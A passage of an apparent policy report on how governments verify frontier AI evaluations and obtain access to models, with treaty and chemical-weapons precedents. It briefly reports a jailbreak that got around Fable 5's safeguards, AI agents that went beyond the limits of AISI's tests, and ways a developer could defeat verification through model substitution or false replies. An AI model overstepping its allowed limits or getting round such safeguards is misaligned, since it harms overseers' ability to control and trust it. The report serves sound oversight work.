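The lowest layer of software is secret, so nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues note that this layer is the same for every customer, which makes it hard to use against one victim. That may reassure a company, but a rival state might still fear that the chip maker's government had ordered it to help. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Baker, Kulp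 and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise expected that states could get around chip-based checks until research had made substantial progress.

Whoever starts the enclave can also switch it off, so a developer who starts it could stop a test that was going badly and blame a fault. The outside state or a third party should therefore start the enclave, and its log should record every interrupted run.

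The parties must also decide what leaves the enclave. AVERI's staff received the model's answers and graded them by hand. A developer state would be unlikely to let a foreign government take away working cyberattacks. A program inside the enclave could grade the answers and release only the scores, but both sides would have to trust that program. Long cyber tests, in which a model uses tools against a simulated network, would put much more software inside the enclave for both sides to review.

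Model size is another obstacle. The 2026 pilots used a single NVIDIA H100 chip and one of Google's lighter models. The largest models need many chips working together, and according to the 2024 report, the timing of messages between chips could leak details of a model's design.

The initialization problem also applies here, because a developer could put a weaker model into the enclave than the one it sells. To rule this out, the state can compare the tested model's fingerprint with that of the model in use. Some commercial services already provide part of what this requires. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside an enclave under a public policy. The policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. A developer would have to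 offer something similar for every deployed copy of a model, including those it used only internally.

### Proving that a test was run

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer would commit to a model, a set of questions and the answers, then generate a zero-knowledge proof that the model gave those answers to those questions. A foreign government could check the proof on its own computer without receiving the model, the questions or the answers. In principle the method works for any calculation, including running an AI model, though that calculation is very long.

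Proving the result of a long test is expensive. Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model, because the proof has to account for all the arithmetic. The hypothetical cyber test would cost about $2,000 to run. If the proof cost 1,000 times as much, a multiple chosen only for illustration, it would cost $2 million. The proof would also have to cover the software the model was attacking. Otherwise the developer could feed the model false replies and produce a valid proof that it had failed.

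For now, repeating a random sample of the runs is more practical. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could rerun part of a developer's declared work on small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question on different equipment, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how closely the results must match.

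Outside states can help build these tools before seeing any confidential evidence, as Norway did. A state that helped design the equipment will find it easier to trust a one-word result from it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verification research may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals.

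### A true answer to the wrong question

Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would show only that a given test on a given model gave a given result, not that the test was well chosen, the elicitation was strong enough or the threshold was in the right place. Scher and Thiergart caution that evaluation science is still at an early stage, so states may be unable to verify many important properties of AI systems even after engineers solve the security problems.

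If the developer in the invented cyber test used only its ordinary tools, the fingerprints would match, the enclave would be genuine and the proof would be valid. Every government would receive a correct report that the model had stayed below the threshold in that test. Governments might trust this report more than an unverified statement from the developer, although it would be just as misleading.

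An outside state can reduce this risk by asking for the same test at several computing budgets, or by hiring its own specialists to write the tools and run them in the enclave. The developer might resist, because better tools take time to build and could produce results it would rather not see.

The choice of threshold is harder to check. A government can use an enclave to confirm that a model solved fewer than 20 tasks, but not to determine whether a model that solves 19 is safe for its own hospitals.

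## Which governments have been shown frontier AI evidence, and on what terms?

No treaty gives states a right to see frontier AI evidence, so in 2026 governments had to negotiate for it with companies and the US government. The best-documented dispute concerns Mythos, a line of Anthropic models that are exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the first version in the month Anthropic announced it. The US government later ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait until September to test a later version of Mythos.

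News reports often use the word "access" for three different things. Access to a model lets a government run its own tests or use the model to look for security flaws in its own software. Access to evaluation results lets it read the results of tests run by others. A role in setting the threshold lets it influence what level of danger is considered unacceptable. A government can have a model to test but no influence over the threshold.

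### Anthropic chooses its partners

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but decided against a general release, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities". Instead, it offered the model to a limited set of partners for defending computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme began with more than forty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google. It grew to about 200, including NATO, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

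AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview on 13 April. MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026) reports that the model was the first AI system to complete the institute's simulated cyberattack. It succeeded almost three quarters of the time on a set of tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reports that the simulated attack had 32 steps and that the model finished it in three of ten attempts.

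AISI published the number of attempts as well as the verdict, so governments that had never tested the model could apply their own scoring rule. A government that required five successes in ten attempts, for example, would count this result as a failure.

The EU had no such access. Lucilla Sioli, director of the European Commission's AI Office, confirmed to a European Parliament committee on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic declined to attend the hearing, citing short notice. That month, thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission, calling for ENISA to get the model. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission its own new cyber model and began contacting member states.

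Anthropic said it limited access because of the potential for misuse, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, said the Commission wanted access because it needed "a clear picture on the potential risks". Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, did not think the matter urgent, and told the hearing that companies were already patching their software successfully with less sophisticated models. He had a point about defence, but a government can't judge whether Mythos is too dangerous by testing a weaker model.

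Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, and the company then offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. ENISA would join as a network defender, limited to defensive use like the other partners, rather than as a regulator checking a company's claims. Those terms suit an agency looking for holes in European software, but may not suit one trying to measure how far the model could get in an attack.

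CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, argued that when the EU must ask a private company's permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure, it is "queuing" for the technology rather than shaping it.

### The American order of June

In early June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners.

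On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

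The department cited national security. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The department did not publish its directive. In a statement reposted in The Peak Buzz's *Anthropic cuts off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access following government order*, Anthropic complained that the government "did not provide specific details of its national security concern" and had described the evidence only verbally. If that account is right, even the developer had no document it could check.

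The underlying dispute was about a threshold. Anthropic held that the flaws found through the jailbreak were minor and that other models could also find them. It later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. It warned that no company could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the government's standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

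By this reasoning, a jailbreak should count only if it gives an attacker help unavailable elsewhere. The government could answer that one harmless demonstration does not show how much the jailbreak can unlock, especially in a model stronger than its rivals. To choose between these positions, a state would need to know what else the jailbreak made Fable 5 do. That information belongs to the most sensitive layer of an evaluation file, and no outside state is known to have received it.

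After the US order, some early partners, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost the access it had been promised (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The European Commission responded that American controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

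Most European politicians complained about losing a tool rather than about being denied the evidence. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) quotes a British member of parliament on hospitals and researchers suddenly losing Fable 5, and a Finnish member of the European Parliament on technology that a foreign government can switch off overnight. These complaints are serious, but a European substitute for Fable 5 would not have shown whether the American decision was justified.

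### Who got the models back

On 26 June the US government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The same day, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 model only to government-approved partners. For a few weeks, the government helped choose the first users of both companies' strongest models.

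Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new safeguard. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the safeguard blocked the jailbreak "in over 99% of cases". A government that received only this percentage could not tell how much protection the safeguard offered. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If only 0.1% got through, the chance would be about 10%. But real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic can close a suspicious account long before the hundredth try.

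Anthropic also offered the US government expanded early access to its models to end the dispute, according to a summary in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The developer state therefore gained a better view of future models from the dispute. By contrast, the European Commission confirmed on 1 July that Anthropic's offer to ENISA "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

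On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The months of negotiation beforehand were about how far ENISA could use the model, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). The agency received Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September.

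The contrast suggests that a company willing to share can do so quickly, although OpenAI did not have to restart its talks after an export ban. Evidence can also easily go out of date during a delay. Mythos 5 was the newest of its line for about 12 weeks, until Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The talks with ENISA had lasted longer than that.

Even then, neither Anthropic nor the Commission said publicly which configuration ENISA was testing, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* points out. A version with stronger safeguards could refuse tasks that the unrestricted one would complete, so a government reading ENISA's findings should first ask which version the agency tested.

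### Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, and Britain's AISI did not receive it before its release. The *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave no public reason.

AISI had until then been the foreign evaluator with the deepest access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI could test Mythos 5 even while the US government restricted the model to selected American organisations. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a 35-page report in which AISI disclosed that agents had gone beyond the limits of its tests. To measure the models' full abilities, AISI had disabled some cybersecurity safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

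The same limit explains why the public release of Fable 5.1 did not make up for the loss of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with the two models, states that they have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. AISI could buy access to Fable 5.1 like anyone else. But when that model refuses to attack a network, a tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard stopped it.

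British officials feared a wider turn towards protectionism among American companies. In public, the Cabinet Office was milder, pointing out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. But on 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not receive the next models from either company.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said that the institute would again test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that this followed a White House hold. This suggests that the US government caused at least the September interruption, but it does not prove that the government also asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1.

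Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more refusals because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory.

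Newton-Rex identifies the underlying weakness, but a British law might not have fixed it. Although Parliament could ban the sale of an untested model in Britain, it could not make an American company export a model that the US government had told it to keep in the United States. As of December 2026, Britain's access depends on the companies' consent, the US government's tolerance and a minister's assurance about future models.

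The loss also affected countries that had never asked for access to a model. AISI publishes much of what it finds, so its tests give every government a second opinion from outside the United States. When AISI does not test a model, small states lose that opinion too.

### What each government obtained

| Government or body | Access to a model | Access to results | A say in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
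| United States | Early access, including to Mythos 5.1 for some American organisations | An offer of expanded early access after June | Used export controls to stop two models, then set terms for their return |
| United Kingdom (AISI) | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but not Mythos 5.1 before release | Its own findings and published reports | No formal role |
| EU (ENISA) | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, but not Mythos 5.1 as of September | Its own findings and published reports | No formal role |
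| EU (AI Office) | A legal power to demand it since August | A legal power to demand them | Can order a company to reduce a risk |
| Most other states | Products on general sale | Published reports | None |

The published reports include findings and caveats as well as a verdict. The system card for Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the next threshold, at which it could replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon. The results of METR's outside tests matched the company's assessment of a different risk, that the model might speed up AI research.

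But Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outsiders can't repeat all of them. Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, examined the earlier card in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* and found that nobody outside the company could reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because they depended on internal testing frameworks and proprietary methods. Norway has no frontier developer, and a state in that position can do little more with public documents than identify where it has to take the company's word.

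One result in the newer card shows why having a say in the threshold is separate from seeing the evidence. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, saying that the model scored too high for the test to separate stronger models from weaker ones and that the targets were simulated people.

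Both reasons are sensible, but a government worried about its next election might still prefer to treat an inconclusive result as crossing the threshold until better evidence arrives. Under Anthropic's policy the company decides, and other governments can read its explanation but have no procedure for contesting it. Only the United States has shown that it can impose a different answer. It did so in June through export controls, without a process for other states to give evidence.

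### What European law adds

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to demand evidence about AI models that it previously had to request. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a company to provide documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

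Companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Anthropic, must also give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. If broken tools had spoiled 20 of the 200 runs in the invented cyber test, a random sample of five would include a spoiled run only about 41% of the time. The right to request a larger sample is therefore more useful than the guaranteed five.

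It is less certain that these powers reach a model like Mythos 5.1. The Act applies to models on the European market, and Anthropic gives Mythos only to vetted partners. In May, Sioli described the obligations Anthropic would have "if and when" it released Mythos to the general public. But Fable 5.1 is on general sale and has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, so the Commission has a good argument that the two are legally one model. If so, it could demand a version without the extra safeguards. Anthropic could reply that the Act covers only the version it sells.

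An American export order would create a harder conflict. If Washington forbade what Brussels demanded, the company could not obey both and might leave the European market. The AI Office also has limited capacity. The Next Web reports that the office began enforcement with a team of 36.

Perhaps for these reasons, ENISA received Mythos 5 by agreement. The Commission has not said whether its new powers helped bring about the agreement. Under its cybersecurity and AI plan of July 2026, the Commission is working on standard terms for access to advanced models. It is also working with its own research centre to build a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. With that platform, the next negotiation would not have to start by settling where to put the model.

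### Who may see the file inside the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the law to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code and national security, among other interests, and authorities may ask only for data they strictly need. A member state therefore has no automatic right to see an evaluation file that the AI Office has obtained.

Each member state has a representative on the European AI Board. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model and tell it about measures taken against a company, but the Act does not require the office to share the evidence. National authorities can request information in narrower circumstances. For example, if a Portuguese regulator can't finish investigating an AI system used in hiring because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information.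 The office must then pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. This procedure applies only to investigations of systems the Act classes as high-risk, so a government can't use it just because it is worried about cyberattacks.

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts may see more. It can send the AI Office a formal alert when it suspects a model poses a risk at European level, and it can ask the Commission to demand information from a company when the panel needs it for its work. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation, which puts them in much the same position as the trusted intermediaries discussed earlier.

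The AI Act's arrangement resembles the nuclear inspectorate more than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lists data that every member must receive. The Act has no such list, so a Lithuanian minister who wanted to know how hard the testers had tried to elicit a dangerous ability would have to persuade the AI Office to explain.

Article 78 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed an arrangement guaranteeing adequate protection. Brazil or Kenya could negotiate one now, before it needs a particular file. Getting evidence this way might be easier than getting it from the US government, though the Commission could still refuse any individual request.

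European law gives the Commission only an indirect say in thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but that figure determines which companies have extra duties, not which abilities are too dangerous. Under the Code of Practice, each company still defines its own levels of risk. If the Commission disagrees with the result, it can require the company to reduce a serious risk and, as a last resort, restrict the model or order it off the market. The Commission's position is stronger than Britain's because the company has to answer its objection.

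### What the AI institutes share with one another

Government AI institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They compare testing methods and run joint exercises, and have published the results.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta had already published that model's weights, so no company had to share confidential information with ten governments. The exercise helped the institutes learn why their scores differed on the same test, which they would need to understand for any later exchange of confidential results. But membership in the network does not entitle an institute to another member's unpublished findings. Kenya and Britain are both members, but only Britain tested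 Mythos Preview.

Better rules for sharing might narrow that gap. A 2025 proposal would sort information into three groups, which institutes should share, withhold, or consider case by case. In the hypothetical cyber test, institutes would share the scoring rule, withhold working attacks, and probably decide case by case whether to share details of elicitation.

Such a scheme would still depend on what companies allow. An institute that received a model under a confidentiality agreement may have promised not to pass on the results, whatever category they fall into. Institutes could ask for a standard clause that lets them give the shareable items to the whole network. Companies might accept it, since they already publish some of the same facts.

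McBride's argument suggests that US officials could see a British-led network that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. A clause that covered only harmless facts would be easier to defend against that charge than a demand that every member receive the model.

### Talks between rivals and the UN panel

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Such a channel can carry a warning after something has gone wrong, but it does not by itself let either government examine the tests behind the other's decision to release a model. After the two presidents met in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The public statements therefore contain no procedure for confidential evidence that other countries could copy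 or join.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has a broader membership and a different task. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research and write a yearly summary meant to inform policy without prescribing it. This mandate gives the panel no power to obtain a company's transcripts. The panel could still help outside states by using published material to explain which facts an evaluation must report before anyone can judge it.

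### Who would receive the information under a treaty?

Two proposals for international agreements differ greatly on which governments would see the evidence and on what terms. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. The agreement would set up a technical body to check compliance, and this body could not withhold any information from the United States.

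A rule like this might help persuade Washington to accept limits on its own companies, but it would also make other members more cautious. A government that opened a data centre to inspectors, or passed on intelligence about a neighbour, would have to assume that American officials could read whatever the technical body learned. The research on the IAEA described earlier suggests that states share more when an international body protects what they supply. A guarantee for one member could therefore leave all of them, including the United States, with less information.

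Belfield proposed an International AI Agency in 2025, modelled on the IAEA. It would monitor how countries regulate frontier AI and certify those whose regulation met an agreed standard. Countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. The agency would thus mainly judge national regulators, and the evidence about a particular model would presumably stay with the national regulator and the agency's staff.

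This would treat members more equally, but only in a limited way. An outside state would learn that the American system had passed inspection, but not whether the latest model could break into its hospitals' computers. It might learn more about that model from the company's system card. The chip rule would also burden countries that import chips more than a country whose companies design them.

An outside state could ask for both texts to be amended to guarantee the list of evaluation facts discussed earlier. The United States could keep its full access under the November draft, and Belfield's agency could keep the transcripts. The most likely US objection is that even scores and computing budgets would show a rival how far American companies have got. That is a reason to classify the list at a high level. AISI also published figures of this kind about Mythos Preview in April.

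## Does confidential access end up with a few rich states?

A draft AI treaty that guaranteed the United States everything a technical body learned would have a precedent. In December 2002 the UN Security Council gave its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) the full text of Iraq's declaration on its weapons programmes, but gave the ten elected members an edited version, although they had the same duty to judge it.

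### What the elected members missed

Iraq handed over the declaration on 7 December. It was 11,807 pages long, according to the British Joint Intelligence Committee's *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002). The day before, all 15 Council members had agreed to wait while UN experts removed anything that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The experts needed seven to ten days. Preston (2002) reports that senior American officials decided they did not want to wait, and persuaded the other four permanent members to support them.

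On 8 December the Council's presidency announced that it would release the document to members "with the expertise to assess the risks of proliferation", according to UN News' *Security Council decides to release Iraqi arms declaration to some members* (2002). These were the five permanent members. The Associated Press reported that American officials took the Council's only copy to Washington and made duplicates for the other four.

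The elected members received about 3,000 pages on 18 December, as RFE/RL (2002) reported. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, was due to give the Council his first assessment the next day. By then the United States had held the full text for nine days.

The non-proliferation reason was sound for weapon designs. The five permanent members are also the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, so they would have learned little from a bomb design. But the nuclear part had only about 2,400 pages, according to Outlook India's *The Iraqi Declaration*, and cutting all of them would have left more than 9,000. Inspectors also screened the chemical and biological part, and having nuclear weapons is a poor basis for deciding who should read about chemical ones. Norway and Singapore were among the ten elected members, and both now have laboratories that the OPCW trusts with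 real samples.

Syria's ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, attended the closed meeting on 19 December but did not take part. His reason, according to UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002), was that the ten elected members did not have the full text and so could not evaluate it. He still insisted that Iraq had cooperated fully with inspectors.

The missing pages probably would not have changed many minds. The Joint Intelligence Committee found that Iraq had already given the UN most of the information in some form, and that the new material found so far did not alter British views. Those views were wrong in important respects even though Britain had the full text. Investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the 2003 invasion.

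The editing did more damage to the elected members' ability to check others' claims. Britain's ambassador told reporters there was "no doubt" the declaration contained omissions. A government with 3,000 pages could not easily tell whether Iraq had left a subject out or the UN had cut it. The UN could have reduced this problem by leaving a short label for each cut, such as "detonator design, 14 pages". An AI evaluation file should have similar labels, because a missing test is evidence of a weak evaluation only if the reader knows nobody removed it.

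### Which countries can test a chemical sample

Access to the OPCW's chemical samples depends on passing a test. The OPCW sends real samples only to designated laboratories, which have to keep proving their skill in regular trials. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 of them in March 2026, four of them under temporary suspension. Sorted by the OPCW's own regional groups, they are distributed as follows:

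| Region | Laboratories | Countries with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the United States, Australia and Türkiye) | 14 | 13 |
| Asia | 10 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe (including Russia) | 4 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 1 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 |

Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean have 85 of the OPCW's 193 members but only one of its 29 designated laboratories. Wealth explains only part of this, since India, Pakistan and Iran have designated laboratories and Canada and Italy do not. Most of the laboratories belong to armed forces or defence research institutes, so military spending on chemistry matters as well as national income.

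Iran's place on the list shows an advantage of admitting laboratories by examination. Its laboratory earned the top grade in the trial that ended in March 2026. If Western governments had invited the laboratories instead, they would probably have left Iran out.

Most countries have no designated laboratory because they lack the equipment and trained chemists, but confidentiality makes the consequences worse. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, laboratories work under strict secrecy agreements, and the OPCW does not disclose which ones took part in a case. A country without a designated laboratory therefore cannot ask for part of a sample and check the result at home.

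The OPCW has tried to widen its network of designated laboratories. Since 2019 it has run a British-funded project to establish one in Africa, and in 2021 a Brazilian army laboratory became the first in Latin America. Algeria's police laboratory took longer to qualify. OPCW experts first assessed it in 2014 and drew up a plan, its scientists trained in Finland, and in 2023 the EU paid for a partnership with a German military laboratory. The OPCW announced the Algerian laboratory's designation in July 2024, and its Director-General celebrated having a designated laboratory on every continent (OPCW, 2024).

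A year later, Algeria's laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals in a trial but also reported one that the OPCW judged to be a false positive, which brings an automatic F (OPCW, 2025). After taking ten years to qualify, the laboratory was listed for less than two. It is not on the March 2026 list, most likely because of this result.

Other African laboratories are getting closer to designation, which requires three A's, or two A's and a B, in three consecutive trials. Laboratories from Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, South Africa and Tanzania took part in the next trial, and the OPCW (2026) gave Nigeria and South Africa a B for identifying six chemicals out of seven. After that B, each would have needed A's in its next two trials, which together normally take about a year.

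### The test-ban treaty's open data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is a useful contrast because its members share monitoring data much more freely. The treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has 187 signatories but is not yet in force because several states that must ratify it have not done so. Its organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles. Every signatory is entitled to the raw measurements and the analysts' bulletins, whether or not it hosts any of the sensors.

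By the mid-2010s, well over 100 states, about two-thirds of the signatories, had opened accounts to receive the data. Having an account does not prove that a state studies the measurements, but far fewer states, only 35, received the OPCW's confidential declarations electronically in 2025. Some other members collected theirs by hand, but the figures still suggest that secrecy reduces use even when the rules treat every member equally.

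Wide access also makes missing data harder to hide. In August 2019, within days of a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data. Other governments could see this and ask why. If the test-ban treaty organization in Vienna had sent the measurements to only five governments, the rest would have had to learn about the missing data from one of those five.

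The comparison only partly holds for AI. A tremor record can reveal that someone tested a bomb, but nobody can learn to build one from it. Scores, computing budgets and scoring rules are similar, but people could learn how to carry out an attack from transcripts of successful ones.

### How secrecy narrows the circle

Handling confidential evidence is expensive, and much of the cost is fixed. Suppose a secure room and its vetted staff cost €400,000 a year, however many files they handle. A developer state that reads 40 evaluation files a year pays €10,000 per file, while an outside state that reads two pays €200,000. The outside state may sensibly decide not to build the room, even if its experts are capable of assessing the files.

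Prior agreements take time as well as money. An office that completed five security agreements a year would need 38 years to cover 190 partner countries. Someone has to choose the order, and allies will usually come first. The EU's 2019 list of 12 partners fits this pattern, with none in Africa or Latin America.

When the holder of the evidence chooses who sees it, a state can meet every security requirement and still have to wait for access. ENISA waited months for a Mythos model that Britain's institute had already tested. The holder can also withdraw access, so a government that expects to need the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. A fee or a security inspection does not create that pressure if everyone who pays or passes gets access.

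Reciprocity favours states with secrets to trade, because an intelligence agency may show another agency an assessment in the expectation of getting something useful in return. Carnegie and Carson's warning about the influence of well-informed suppliers applies here too. Many outside states have no foreign intelligence on AI companies to offer, but they may have something else a developer wants, such as private tests in their own languages or knowledge of how attackers target their hospitals. Singapore contributed such tests to the enclave trial with Google's model. But a state should not need to have something to offer before it can learn about a danger to its own citizens.

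If each of these four barriers stopped half of the states that had passed the earlier ones, only about 12 of 193 would get through. In practice, the same states would fail at several barriers, so the number would be somewhat higher. Still, access can end up limited to a small group of states without anyone planning to exclude most of the world.

### The case for five readers

Supporters of a small circle argue, with good reason, that sharing files with fewer governments makes a leak less likely. If each government has an independent 1% chance of leaking a file in a year, the chance of at least one leak among five governments is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Among 193 governments, it is 86%, as calculated earlier for chemical-style circulation. A leaked working attack cannot be recalled, so one careless recipient can undo the precautions of all the others.

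Small groups have other advantages. Five governments can meet within an hour of a warning. Leaks are easier to trace, which makes each recipient more careful. Suppliers may also share more evidence when they know exactly who will read it.

The leak calculation uses the same risk for every government, but some governments are more likely to leak than others. Suppose 183 governments each have a 0.2% chance of leaking and ten have a 5% chance. The chance of at least one leak is about 59%. Excluding the ten riskier governments lowers it to about 31%, and the other 183 still have the file. Inspecting how each recipient protects its secrets could therefore reduce the danger considerably without excluding most states.

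Rich and large states can be risky recipients too. A large government may let many more people read a file, and the most capable foreign spies are likely to target it. Suppose each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year. Five governments with 100 readers each would have about a 39% chance of at least one leak that year, compared with about 18% for 193 governments with one reader each. Limiting how many people read a secret file may therefore protect it better than limiting how many countries receive it.

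Leaks are not fully independent either. Many recipients may use the same software, so one flaw could expose several copies at once. Attackers also look for the weakest recipient rather than choosing at random. This is a good reason to set a minimum standard of protection, check that recipients meet it, and refuse copies to any government that fails, however powerful it is.

The harm from a leak matters as much as its probability. If leaked scores would cause €1 million of commercial damage and a leaked working attack €1 billion, then at the original 1% rate, giving the scores to 193 governments has an expected cost of about €860,000 a year. Giving the attack to only five has an expected cost of about €49 million a year. The risk of leaks is therefore a strong reason to share working attacks with only a few governments, but a developer state that withholds scores for the same reason is overprotecting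 them.

### Making access a right

States with a right to receive named items don't need an invitation or something to trade. The OPCW showed how this can work in January 2026, when its staff went to a Syrian military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. The cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials said they had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

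According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the organisation sent Syria a formal note about the missing cylinders on 28 January. A 2013 Council decision requires it to share such information with all members, so it circulated the note to them on 4 February, seven days later. That would be fast enough for some decisions about AI models but slow for an attack already under way. An automatic system could send an AI model's scores the same day.

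This right covers only the information that the treaty body holds. In February 2026, five European governments told the OPCW that their national investigations had found that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in 2024, had been poisoned with the toxin epibatidine. The OPCW circulated their statement and Russia's replies to all members, but it could not circulate any laboratory data that the five governments had not shared with it. An AI treaty would have the same gap unless it required developer states to give the treaty body the listed items.

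The leak figures show that access by right carries little security risk only for the less dangerous layers. It also leaves each government to pay for its own secure room if the items are highly classified.

### Letting a region share a reader

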